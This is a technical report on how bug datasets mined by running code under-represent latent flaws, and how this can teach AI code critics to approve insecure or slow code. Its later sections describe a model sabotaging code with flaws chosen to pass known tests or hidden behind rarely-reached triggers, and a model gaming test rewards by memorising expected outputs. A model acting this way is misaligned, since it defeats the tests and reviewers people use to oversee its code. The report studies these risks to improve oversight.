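# Selection Bias Toward Observable Failures in Bug Datasets Mined by Running Code

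## How bugs are collected by running code and used to train critics

A bug dataset is a collection of faulty programs, usually with a description of each fault and some way to check a repair. Researchers use these datasets to compare debugging tools and to train language models. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth et al., 2025) found 151 of them in peer-reviewed papers published before 2025. Some models trained on faulty code are critics, which point out what is wrong with another model's output. A convenient way to get faulty code for a critic is to run many model-written programs and keep the ones that visibly fail. A dataset collected this way is an execution-mined dataset.

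Collecting bugs by running code may create a selection bias toward observable failures. A program that crashes enters the dataset, but other flawed programs may pass every check and be left out. These include programs that give the right answers but take an hour to do so, that nobody could safely modify a year later, that have a security hole, or that a model sabotaged on purpose. If critics train mostly on the bugs in the dataset, they may be weakest on the kinds that were left out.

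In this report, a flaw is anything wrong with a piece of code, including slowness and poor structure. A bug is a flaw that makes the program behave differently from what people intended. An observable failure is a crash, a wrong output or a failed test on an input that somebody ran. A flaw is latent if it has not yet produced an observable failure.

In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". Its solution worked out the full path and checked whether it began with "/safedir". If a programmer tested the function on "/safedir/notes.txt", which should open, and "/etc/passwd", which should not, it would pass both tests. But it would also open "/safedir_old/payroll.txt", which is outside the directory but begins with the same characters.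 The bug is latent only relative to the two inputs tested, and running the function on a path like the third would expose it.

### Why critics need code with known flaws

Developers train critics because people are losing the ability to check model-written code themselves, partly because there is so much of it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year and review became a bottleneck. Before the company introduced an automated reviewer, only 16% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) received substantive comments. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder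 to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviews less thorough than they wanted to give had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

The other part is subtlety. In the same survey, 40% reported meeting subtly incorrect code more often than before and 26% less often. The difference is real but not overwhelming, and it relies on the memories of developers at one company. The interviews are better evidence of how this happens. Developers described changes that passed their tests or fixed the problem at hand but caused damage elsewhere. One recalled an AI-written fix that broke the way people nearly always view their mail, which the team realised only after the change had been merged. OpenAI had described the same difficulty in training two years earlier. As ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the people whose ratings its training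 depends on became less able to rate its answers correctly.

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. A critic is one such method. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the OpenAI researcher Maja Trębacz said that the human ability to verify code should grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a specially trained reviewer was already checking every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 outside it each day. They were concerned about severe bugs and vulnerabilities that AI introduces "whether accidentally or intentionally".

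Training a critic requires someone or something to grade its critiques. If a critic comments that a line is insecure, the grader has to decide whether that is true and whether the critic missed something worse. A person who could do both reliably would hardly need the critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore started mostly from code with a flaw they already knew about. The grader then has to judge whether the critique mentions that flaw, which is much easier. They found that raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug.

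### Where known flaws come from

People can insert bugs by hand. To train the critic CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to model-written answers and explain each one as if they had caught it in review. This method gives control over which bugs go in, and the bugs need not cause a failure. But the work is slow, and the bugs people think of may not resemble the mistakes models make.

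People can also report flaws they notice. McAleese and colleagues had a second set of this kind, made up of answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. These mistakes are natural but typically easier to catch, since someone had already caught them. Relying on people to notice flaws limits which ones are collected. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known issues their reviewer could recover, but cautioned that the test set held only issues people had already identified, so it could not show whether anything new the reviewer raised was correct. Writing critiques by hand is also slow, taking contractors in the CriticGPT study a median of about fifty minutes per answer.

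Running the code removes most of that labour. The automatic pipeline in *SWE-Factory* (2025) turned 269 of 671 reported software issues into usable tasks with tests, at an average cost of $0.045 each. The lower cost makes larger datasets possible. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, the median manually collected dataset had 298 entries and the median automatically collected one had 1,158, though the automatic methods included searching project histories for words like "fix" as well as running code. The failures can also be natural, meaning that a model produced them while trying to do something else.

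Running code also leaves less room for dispute about whether a test passed. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, give this objectivity as a main attraction of unit tests. *SWE-Factory* determined whether tests had passed from the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, and this matched manual inspection in every case. However, a failed test does not always mean that the code is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of a training set called SWE-Gym, found that a task no model ever solved was more likely than not to have a test that rejects correct fixes. In one such task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the issue asked but got no credit, because the test also required a feature that the issue never mentioned.

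### The mining pipeline, step by step

A test is a short program that runs some part of the code on a chosen input and checks the result. The oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right. It is usually an assertion inside the test, such as a statement that the output must equal 7, but a crash detector or a person looking at the screen can also serve as an oracle. A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. A fail-to-pass test fails on the flawed version of a program and passes on the repaired one, so it is the standard evidence that a repair has removed a particular bug.

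Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used fail-to-pass tests to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark drawn from the histories of 12 Python projects. They took accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also altered the tests. They ran the new tests on the old code, then again after applying the rest of the change, and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. Of about 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 cases remained, though some of the loss came from the earlier requirements of a linked issue and altered tests. The median remaining case has 51 further tests that check for regressions.

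That procedure depends on people having made and repaired the mistakes. Pipelines for model-written code dispense with the history, and a generic one goes like this:

1. An engineer or an agent prepares a container, a sealed environment that holds the code, its tests and all the software it depends on, so that every run happens under the same conditions.
2. A model writes a program, or changes an existing one.
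3. The pipeline runs the tests and records which passed, which failed and what error messages appeared.
4. The pipeline keeps the code if at least one test failed. Selection happens here.
5. A language model writes a description of the bug from the output of the failed tests.
6. The pipeline discards the code that passed, or labels it correct.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) follows the first five steps closely, although it was built to train code-repair agents instead of critics. It instructs an agent to add a feature to a working project without breaking anything, and adds an entry to the dataset when an existing test breaks. That test serves as a regression test for the feature and a fail-to-pass test for the repair.

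Step 4 can admit too much, because tests sometimes fail when a software package is missing. *SWE-Factory* sets such cases aside as unsuitable. Step 4 also discards test-passing code, meaning code that passes every test it was run against, along with any latent flaws in it. These omissions are harder to see because nothing records them. Step 5 narrows the data further. A program that fails one test may also be insecure, but a description written from the failed test's output will cover that failure and probably nothing else.

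Step 6 varies between pipelines. In BugPilot, if no test fails, the agent must keep changing the code until one does, which is slightly at odds with the claim that the bugs are natural. Pipelines for training critics usually need examples of sound code as well as flawed code, and they treat programs that pass the tests as sound. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their critic to imitate critiques written by a model that was given a hint based on the test results. For a program that passed some tests and failed others, the hint contained the input, the expected output and the actual output. For a program that passed every test, it stated that the solution was correct and recommended brief, positive feedback.

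Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, had a model write solutions to programming problems and labelled a solution True if it passed more than 80% of the tests and False otherwise. They didn't require a perfect score because some tests ran so long that correct solutions timed out. To save more time, they had already dropped every test case longer than 200 tokens (word fragments), which cut the average input from 96,208 characters to 40. Both decisions make sense when training with limited resources, but they make slow code harder to detect, because a wasteful method and an efficient one finish about equally fast on 40 characters, and a solution can fail almost a fifth of its tests and still be labelled True.

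### The argument in three links

The case against relying on execution-mined datasets to train critics is a chain of three claims.

1. Running code filters flaws. A flaw enters the dataset only if it causes an observable failure on the inputs that the pipeline ran.
2. The flaws that the filter keeps out are common in model-written code, and serious.
3. Critics inherit the filter. A critic that trains on such a dataset misses the excluded flaws more often than it would if its training data had included them.

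If all three claims hold, people who rely on such a critic to oversee code they cannot check themselves get the least help with the flaws that matter most. Any one of the claims could be false even if the others are true. The dataset could be biased without causing harm if the excluded flaws were rare or trivial, or if critics generalised well from crashes to security holes.

Bug datasets mined by running code contain only observable failures almost by definition, but how much they exclude is an open question. Sonwane and colleagues include the tests that verify a fix in their definition of a bug, so a flaw that no test exposes cannot be an entry. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about datasets mined from automated build systems, which leave out defects that appear only in production. Still, the size of the gap depends on the oracle. If a test with large inputs has a time limit, slowness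 becomes an observable failure. Similarly, a test that tries to escape from "/safedir" can expose the hole in the function meant to prevent it.

The second link depends on counting and on judging severity. Sabotage needs separate treatment because an accidental flaw passes the tests by luck, whereas a model that set out to sabotage a program and knew the tests would choose a flaw they miss. The rarity of such flaws among ordinary mistakes would then be weak evidence of how often sabotage gets through.

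The third link is likely to be the most disputed, but the training objectives give some reason to believe it. Cao and He's critic learns to predict whether a program passes and to classify failures as syntax, import, type, assertion, timeout, runtime exception or unknown. It is also trained to score passing programs higher than failing ones. If s⁺ is its score for a program that passes and s⁻ its score for one that fails the same task, the penalty is max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻)), where m is a fixed margin, 0.2 in their experiments. Suppose the passing program has a security hole and the failing one has a trivial mistake in its output format. A careful engineer might well rank the insecure program lower, but a critic that does so is penalized.

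In the second stage of training by Xie and colleagues, the critic is rewarded when a revision based on its critique passes all the tests. If the code already passes, correctly warning about a latent flaw cannot raise the reward, and can lower it if the revision breaks something. Discarding the passing code at step 6 would bias the critic less, because the critic would lack examples of latent flaws but would not be trained to approve code that contains them.

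None of this proves that critics end up missing latent flaws. A critic starts out as a general language model trained on a good deal of text about security and software design, and a modest amount of further training may leave most of that knowledge usable. CriticGPT did point out the hole in the "/safedir" function, but most of its training data contained bugs that people had inserted, so its success doesn't test the effect of execution-mined data. Finding a critic that misses latent flaws wouldn't settle the question either, because these flaws may be harder for any critic to find, whatever its training data. Testing the third link requires comparing critics that differ in little besides their training data.

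## What a program run can reveal, and what selection does to a dataset

A flawed program can run thousands of times without failing. For a test to fail, the run has to reach the flawed line, and that line has to give some variable a wrong value. The wrong value then has to spread to the output, and an oracle has to detect it.

*PIE* (Voas, 1992), named for propagation, infection and execution, describes how to estimate the probability of each of the first three conditions by experimenting on a running program. Later researchers added the fourth. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) credits Li and Offutt with the full sequence of reach, infect, propagate and reveal.

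### From a flaw to a failed test

The function that guards "/safedir" can get stuck at several of these steps. It checks the path with Python's startswith(), which compares only the first characters and does not require a slash after "/safedir".

A test on "/etc/passwd" reaches the flawed line, as every call does, but startswith() correctly returns False. Nothing in the program's state is wrong, so the chain stops at the second condition and the test passes. On "/safedir2/x", the check wrongly returns True, the function opens a file it should have refused, and a test that expects a refusal fails.

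Even a well-chosen input can fail to reveal a bug. Suppose the function refuses a path by raising an exception, and the pipeline runs the test in a fresh container where "/safedir2" does not exist. The function wrongly approves the path and tries to open the file, and Python raises an exception because the file is missing. If the test expects an exception but doesn't specify which type, it passes. The error reached the output as an exception of the wrong type, but the oracle didn't detect it.

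Or suppose the file exists but the operating system does not let the program read it. If the function raises the same exception for its own refusals as the operating system does, the wrong True has no effect on the output. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, call this type of error cancelled.

Both cases depend on the program's surroundings as well as the path. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues count configuration settings and database contents among the inputs a tester gives a program. The critique of the "/safedir" function in McAleese and colleagues' paper also warned about symbolic links, which are directory entries that point somewhere else. A link inside "/safedir" can lead to a file outside it, even though the link's path looks innocent. To expose that weakness, a tester has to create the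 link before running the function.

The chance that a run fails is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Voas and Miller explain how to estimate the first three. For execution, they add a print command to a line and count how many runs trigger it. For infection, they make a small change to the line and count how often this changes the program's state. In their illustration, it does so in 345 of 1,000 executions. For propagation, they pause the program, put a random value into a variable, resume, and see whether the output changes. In another illustration, it changes 3 times out of 10. If both figures applied to a line that every run reached, and the oracle noticed every wrong output, a flaw there would make about one run in ten fail.

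These probabilities depend on both the program and how its inputs are chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that one random path in 1,000 begins with "/safedir" and continues with something other than a slash. Twenty random tests would then expose the flaw about 2% of the time, and a tester would need 693 for an even chance of exposing it. A security engineer who had seen the mistake before would probably expose it with the first test.

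Flaws in code like the guard are also hard to detect by testing. Voas and Miller report that faults are more likely to survive testing when a piece of code has more possible inputs than possible outputs. An access check takes an unlimited number of paths and returns one of two decisions, so a wrong method still gives the right decision most of the time.

Du and colleagues measured where the chain breaks in practice. They made 43,577 small artificial changes, called mutations, to ten open-source Java projects and tracked the effects through more than 1.1 million test runs. They illustrate the method with a subscription service that charges a customer's wallet and then activates the membership. Changing "less than zero" to "less than or equal to zero" in one line makes the program cancel the membership of anyone whose wallet is empty after paying. The test still passes because it checks that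 the charge went through and that the wallet holds 0, but doesn't check the membership.

Depending on the project, between 64.3% and 94.1% of the runs that executed a mutation reached a wrong state, and in 84.9% to 92.6% of those the error was still present when the test finished. The share of runs with a surviving error that failed the test varied most. It was 60.3% to 95.2% in nine of the projects, but the proportions Du and colleagues give work out at only about 29% in the tenth, a library for reading keyboard input. Many test runs therefore end with an error that no assertion checks for.

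These rates don't necessarily hold for security holes or the mistakes of language models, because the mutations were mechanical edits to single instructions and the study left out every run that didn't reach the mutation.

### What an oracle can notice

Barr and colleagues judge oracles against a hypothetical oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, so an unsound oracle lets flaws through. It is complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms.

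A crash detector is convenient for mining because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for. Barr and colleagues call it an implicit oracle. It raises few false alarms, since a crash is nearly always a mistake, but it is far from sound. It would accept the "/safedir" function on every path discussed so far, because opening the wrong file does not cause a crash. Comparing the program with its previous version would also miss the bug if that version used startswith() too.

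A variant of the guard could make the right decisions but be very slow. It could list every file under "/safedir", however deep, and allow a path only if it finds it in the list. With a few million files, each call might take minutes. Voas and Miller define failure as an incorrect output. Under that definition, this variant never meets the second condition, because no variable ever holds a wrong value.

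Barr and colleagues define observation more broadly, to include execution time, power consumption and heat as well as output. By that definition the slow variant does produce a bad result, but it fails the fourth condition because an ordinary assertion checks only the returned file. A time limit would provide the missing oracle, but the variant would still pass if the test directory held only three files.

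Now suppose a programmer pastes a correct check into ten functions instead of putting it in one place. No input makes this code go wrong. The duplicated-code variant fails the second condition on every possible run, and a better oracle would not help because the run contains nothing to observe. The harm comes later, when somebody moves the permitted directory and updates only nine copies. A test might well expose the tenth, but the dataset would then record a wrong path in a later version, and the duplication that led to it would still have no label.

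### Properties that no single run can settle

The startswith() flaw is at least a type that one run can demonstrate. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) class access control as a trace property. A trace is the sequence of states in one execution, and a trace property is a requirement that each execution satisfies or violates on its own. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of executions a program can produce. Some security requirements are hyperproperties that nobody can check one execution at a time.

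Noninterference is the standard example. It requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Checking it means comparing what the other users observed with what they would have observed without those commands, and a record of one execution contains only the former.

The guard could have a flaw like this even with a correct path check. Suppose it returns "access denied" when a forbidden file exists and "no such file" when it doesn't. Each message is harmless on its own, but the difference between them lets anyone find out which files exist outside "/safedir". A tester can expose the leak by running the function on the same path with and without the file, but has to think of making that comparison. The team could also require every refusal to read "access denied", and a single run could then show a violation of that stricter rule.

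Clarkson and Schneider give a purer case. One program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret. It violates the policy, but any single run of it could also have been a run of the first program. No assertion about a single run could therefore reject the second program without also rejecting some permitted behaviour of the first.

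Performance requirements divide the same way. A requirement that the mean response time stay under a second within each execution is a trace property, but a requirement that the mean over all executions stay under a second is not, because a ten-second run is acceptable if enough of the others are quick. Strictly, no finite number of slow runs could prove a violation of the second requirement, although in practice a team would accept the evidence of a sample.

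A test can check these properties by making two calls and comparing them. But tests written to confirm that a feature works contain few such comparisons, so flaws that need one to be detected will rarely enter the dataset of a pipeline that depends on those tests.

### Mining as labelling with unequal chances

A mining pipeline labels some flawed programs as bugs and misses others. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have a well-developed theory of this situation, called learning from positive and unlabelled data, where "positive" here means flawed. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records. A patient with no recorded diagnosis of diabetes may still have it, and people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, so the diagnosed cases are not a fair sample of all cases. Similarly, a flawed program is more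 likely to be labelled as a bug if it fails a test.

Let x stand for the features of a program. The capture probability e(x), which Bekker and Davis call the propensity score, is the chance that a flawed program with those features shows an observable failure and gets the label. On a fixed set of repeatable tests, a particular program either always fails or never does, so the probability is an average over a class of programs. A capture probability of 0.04 for security flaws means that 4% of the programs in that class fail.

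If every flaw had the same chance e(x) of getting a label, mining would produce a smaller dataset with the right proportions. Bekker and Davis show that when e(x) varies, the frequency of each kind of flaw among the labelled examples equals its true frequency multiplied by e(x)/c, where c is the share of all flaws that get a label.

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose a model has written 1,000 programs with one flaw each. Functional flaws give wrong results, performance flaws waste time, and maintainability flaws make the code hard to change safely.

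| Kind of flaw | Flaws present | Capture probability | Expected in mined set | Share of mined set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 96% |
| Performance | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Security | 150 | 0.04 | 6 | 2.4% |
| Maintainability | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The mined set has 250 entries, so c is 0.25. Functional flaws make up 40% of the model's errors but 96% of the dataset, because their capture probability is 2.4 times the average. Security flaws fall from 15% to 2.4%. Mining ten times as many programs would give 2,400, 40, 60 and 0 entries. The larger set would have some added value because it has more security flaws to learn from, but its proportions would be just as wrong.

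### How much weighting can restore

One remedy is to give more weight to flaws that are rarely captured. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) start from the observation that a labelled example with capture probability e represents 1/e flawed examples, of which 1/e − 1 went unlabelled. Each captured security flaw therefore counts 25 times, each performance flaw 50 times, and each functional flaw one and two-thirds times. On average, this recovers the original totals of 150 security, 200 performance and 400 functional flaws.

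Their method also corrects for the flawed programs that passed. For every captured security flaw, about 24 others are mislabeled as sound. The method enters the captured flaw a second time, as an example of sound code with a weight of −24, which on average cancels the mislabeled examples. Bekker and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of a classifier's error is unbiased if the capture probabilities are correct.

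An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. If each flaw is captured or missed independently, the estimated number of functional flaws has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of about 16, which is small enough to ignore. For security flaws the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 60, and for performance flaws the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 99. About one time in 57, the pipeline would capture no performance flaws and the estimate would be zero. A critic trained with these weights would also see the same four slow programs 50 times each, and could easily learn their peculiarities instead of what slow programs have in common.

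Weighting cannot recover the maintainability flaws, because their estimated number would be zero captures divided by a capture probability of zero, which is undefined. The dataset contains no information about them, so someone would have to find them by another method.

The capture probabilities must also be estimated or assumed. If the true value for security flaws is 0.04 and an engineer assumes 0.08, the estimate falls from 150 flaws to 75. The mined data cannot reveal the mistake, because six captured flaws is the expected result for both 150 flaws at a capture probability of 0.04 and 12 flaws at 0.5. Bekker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that capture depends on only some of the features that determine whether an example is positive, but they still need further assumptions. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* offers a more general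 assumption about how the labels arise. For code, a more direct approach is to examine a random sample of the programs that passed much more thoroughly.

Weighting by the average capture probability can give the correct total but the wrong mix of flaws. Suppose 10 of the 150 security flaws tend to crash the program, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and the other 140 are silent, such as a missing permission check. If the capture probability is 0.6 for the first group and 0 for the second, the pipeline captures six flaws on average, and the overall capture probability is 0.04, as in the table. Weighting each captured flaw by 25 gives the correct total of 150, but all of that weight goes to flaws that tend to crash the program, and the silent flaws are still missing from the dataset.

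This seems to undermine using a mined dataset's few security entries as a sample of the rest, which is their most natural use. The six flaws were included because they caused failures, so there is no reason to expect the other 144 to resemble them, and some reason to expect them to differ.

### What the labels teach a critic

The same model gives a prediction about critics that train on test results. For a program with features x, the probability of the label "bug" splits into two parts:

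P(label = bug | x) = P(label = bug and flaw | x) + P(label = bug and no flaw | x)

Assume that there are no false alarms, so that sound code never gets the label. The second part is then zero. By the definition of conditional probability, the first part is the probability of a flaw multiplied by the probability of the label given that flaw. The second of these is the capture probability, so

P(label = bug | x) = e(x) · P(flaw | x)

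In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) derived this product as a step toward a result for the simpler case where e(x) is constant.

Suppose a critic scores one point each time it correctly predicts whether a program passed its tests. It is given a program that certainly has a security flaw, of a kind with a capture probability e(x) of 0.04. Answering "bug" scores 0.04 points on average and answering "correct" scores 0.96, so the critic should answer "correct". More evidence of the flaw would not change this, since P(flaw | x) is already 1. The product of P(flaw | x) and e(x) can never exceed e(x), so for any kind of flaw that the tests expose less than half the time, a critic that is good at predicting test results will approve the code.

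Assuming no false alarms is the same as assuming that the oracle is complete, and real tests violate that assumption. If they also reject 5% of programs for irrelevant reasons, whether or not the code is flawed, sound programs would fail 5% of the time and insecure ones 8.8%. The critic still does best by approving both, and the signal that separates them is now weaker relative to the noise.

When every flaw has the same capture probability, the bias is easy to correct. Elkan and Noto show that a classifier trained on such labels still ranks examples in the right order, and that dividing its scores by the capture probability recovers the true probabilities. In an artificial example, they labelled 20% of the positive cases and estimated the capture probability at 0.1928. When capture probabilities differ, the ranking can be wrong. With capture probabilities of 0.04 for security flaws and 0.6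 for functional flaws, a program with a 90% chance of a security flaw scores 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. A program with a 10% chance of a functional flaw scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so it ranks as more suspicious.

In principle, one could correct for this by moving the threshold. Bekker and Davis explain that, with a constant capture probability c, a classifier should call an example positive when its score exceeds 0.5c instead of 0.5. Applying the same reasoning to security flaws alone would put the threshold at 0.02. This correction requires a critic with accurate numerical scores and a developer who knows e for that type of flaw. It is less clear how to apply the correction to a critic that writes prose comments. For maintainability, the score is zero whether the code is excellent or dreadful, so no threshold separates the two.

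We call this effect trained silence. A critic has trained silence about a kind of flaw if its training rewarded it for approving code that contained the flaw. It comes from treating the programs that passed as examples of sound code. The general form of this assumption is that every unlabelled example is negative. Bekker and Davis call it the simplest and most naive assumption available, but say that people often use it because it lets them apply standard methods.

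In the invented data, 750 of the 1,000 flawed programs passed their tests, and all 750 would enter training as examples of good code. The critic would be trained to approve 24 security flaws for every one it was trained to object to.

The alternative is to discard the programs that passed. The critic then has six security flaws, four performance flaws and no maintainability flaws to learn from. This may give it a narrow idea of what bugs look like, but it has not been rewarded for ignoring the other kinds, and nothing in this training contradicts what it had already learned about security. A lack of examples is a much weaker reason to expect the critic to fail than a reward for ignoring flaws would be.

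A developer can make up for missing examples by adding more, but bad labels have to be outnumbered or removed. Suppose someone contributes 50 more security flaws, similar to the 144 that passed but correctly labelled. If the dataset leaves out the programs that passed, the critic has 56 examples, all of which favour objecting. If the dataset includes them, 144 more examples favour approving, and approval remains the better prediction as long as the critic cannot tell the two groups apart. To make objecting the better prediction, the developer would need to add more than 138 flaws or remove the bad labels.

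Discarding the programs that passed also leaves a critic with only broken code to train on. The critic may then learn to flag all code as faulty, so its developers need sound examples from another source, such as code that experts have examined.

Training on programs that failed can also teach the critic to stay silent about some flaws. A description written from a failed test will not mention a security hole in the same program, so a grader who treats every comment outside the description as a false claim would penalise the critic for pointing out the hole. A careful human grader might well reward that comment instead.

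All of this describes a critic that has fully adapted to its reward, but a brief period of extra training may leave it far from fully adapted.

### When the flaws depend on the tests

So far each kind of flaw has had a fixed capture probability. That is reasonable if authors make mistakes without regard to the tests, but in two important cases the tests influence their mistakes.

In the first, the author knows the tests and wants a flaw to get past them. Of the 150 security flaws in the example, 144 pass, and an author who can run the tests before submitting picks one of those. The capture probability of this author's flaws is therefore zero instead of 0.04. Somebody who wanted to leave a hole in the "/safedir" function and saw that the tests used only "/safedir/notes.txt" and "/etc/passwd" could choose startswith() on purpose, and the code would look exactly like an honest mistake.

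McAleese and colleagues used a benign form of this procedure to make their inserted bugs harder. Contractors had access to a critic while they worked and were told to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the research team. The researchers also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project. A saboteur could do the same with a test suite, which would give a more definite answer.

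Keeping the tests secret helps, because the author has to guess what they check. But the author can respond with a flaw that almost no input would reach. If the guard opens any file whose path ends in one particular sequence of 20 lower-case letters, a random sequence of that length would trigger the flaw less than once in 10²⁸ attempts. The run never reaches the flawed behaviour, so a better oracle would not help. A person reading the code might find the condition suspicious, which is one reason not to judge a critic by test results alone.

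The second case can arise without bad intentions. Developers often train models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, or let a model revise its code until it passes. Either process removes the flaws that the tests expose and leaves the others. Voas and Miller describe a similar effect in ordinary random testing, where errors with a large impact tend to appear early and the errors that survive have less and less impact as testing goes on. By impact they mean roughly how often an error makes the program fail, not how much harm it does. The startswith() flaw has a tiny impact in this sense because honest users rarely ask for "/safedir2/x", but an attacker can exploit it with a single request.

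In the invented example, a model that repaired every flaw its tests exposed, and introduced no new ones, would reduce the number of flaws from 1,000 to 750. The remaining flaws would be 160 functional, 196 performance, 144 security and 250 maintainability, so the functional share would fall from 40% to about 21%. Each remaining flaw would have a capture probability of zero under the same tests.

The model might also learn an easier way to earn the reward, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The 250 exposed flaws would then remain in the code, hidden from the tests, and the total would still be 1,000. A pipeline that mined the model's code with those tests would collect an empty dataset either way.

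## What existing bug datasets contain

If running code filters out some kinds of flaw, those kinds should be rarer in datasets that depend on running code than in other bug datasets. The survey by Zhu and colleagues allows a rough check because it classifies 151 datasets by defect type, collection method and whether a user can run the bugs.

Researchers searched four bibliographic databases for terms such as "bug", "fault" and "vulnerability", found 23,057 papers, and kept 329 based on their titles and abstracts. Two of the researchers read those 329 independently, agreed on 308 and settled the rest by discussion.

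Functional defects appear in 100 of the datasets (66.2%), security defects in 48 (31.8%), performance defects in 33 (21.9%) and concurrency defects in 11 (7.3%). Some datasets contain several types, so the shares total more than 100%. Concurrency defects occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. They are difficult for any method that relies on running code, because the same input may fail on one run and pass on the next.

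Zhu and colleagues have no category for code that is hard to maintain, mostly because they define a defect as an unintentional error that can make software behave unexpectedly or fall short of its requirements. Duplicated code that works is not a defect by this definition, and neither is sabotage, which is intentional. The missing category is weak evidence of selection bias because it mainly reflects what researchers in this field mean by a bug.

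### Datasets that depend on running code

Three overlapping groups of datasets in the survey depend on running code. The first contains 39 datasets whose creators reproduced the bugs, usually by running the faulty program and watching it fail. For all but one of these datasets, they tried to reproduce every entry. The second group contains 38 datasets that come as executable frameworks, which let a user fetch a faulty program, build it and run its tests. The third contains 13 datasets whose creators used past failures of tests or automated builds to decide what to collect. This third group is the closest to datasets mined by running code.

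The first row of this table comes from the survey. The other rows are this report's own count, made by matching the survey's list of datasets for each defect type against its lists for each group.

| Group | Datasets | Functional | Performance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 151 | 100 (66%) | 33 (22%) | 48 (32%) |
| Executable frameworks | 38 | 29 (76%) | 3 (8%) | 10 (26%) |
| Bugs reproduced by the creators | 39 | 30 (77%) | 7 (18%) | 8 (21%) |
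| Collected from past test or build failures | 13 | 13 (100%) | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |

Performance defects are much more under-represented than security defects among the executable frameworks. Three of the frameworks contain performance defects and 10 contain security defects. If the frameworks had the same mix as the 133 datasets that Zhu and colleagues could classify, which were the only ones still available, those numbers would be about 8 and 12.

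This difference does not appear in the other two groups. Among the datasets with reproduced bugs, performance bugs are only slightly scarcer than in the survey as a whole, and security bugs are clearly scarcer. One reason is that a framework can be runnable even if nobody has seen every bug in it cause a failure. Of the ten frameworks with security defects, only five are listed as having reproduced bugs. Four of the ten draw on vulnerability databases, where people report security holes, so a hole could enter the dataset without failing a test. The survey lists no comparable source for performance bugs.

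The group of 13 fits the filtering argument best. All 13 datasets contain functional defects, but only one contains performance defects and none contains security defects. At the survey's overall rates, about three would contain performance defects and about four would contain security defects. However, what these datasets cover explains part of the gap. Five draw on student assignments or programming contests, where the programs are small and have little to secure. Three more cover only compiler errors or failures caused by updating a library.

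All these figures count datasets, not bugs. A dataset with one slow program among a thousand crashes would count as containing performance defects, so the share of bugs that are performance defects could be far lower than the table's percentages. Zhu and colleagues also point out that datasets mined from automated builds miss mistakes that developers catch before they submit their code.

Researchers use the runnable datasets heavily. Datasets with runnable bugs receive a mean of 53.65 citations a year, compared with 21.01 for those with only code and 18.07 for those with only descriptions and links. The medians are much closer, at 12.00, 12.75 and 8.50, so a few very popular datasets account for most of the difference. Of the five most cited papers in the survey, four present mainly functional defects and one presents security defects.

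### The same project with three different oracles

Comparing bugs that one team collected in several ways shows the effect of an oracle more directly. *PreciseBugCollector* (Ye, Chen and Le Goues, 2023) combines three sources.

The first source was a national database of vulnerabilities that people had reported and classified. It supplied 8,487 entries, of which 17.1% were cross-site scripting, the most common type. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in another user's browser. The second source was OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to programs to find crashes and similar errors. Its most common type was integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. This made up 19.6% of the 4,115 entries OSS-Fuzz supplied. The second and third most common types from OSS-Fuzz were both memory errors, and neither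 was in the top ten for either of the other two sources.

Ye and colleagues used 16 rules to alter working code in 21 projects. They kept the changes that stopped the code from compiling or made it fail a test. About 410,000 of these changes compiled but failed a test, most often with a failed assertion or an error from using a missing value.

These lists differ as the filtering argument predicts. A website that passes on an attacker's script does not crash, so a crash detector would miss this bug. But the sources also cover software in different languages. About 98% of the OSS-Fuzz entries are in C or C++, where memory errors are common, and nearly all the altered programs that failed tests are in Java. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the oracle from that of the programming language.

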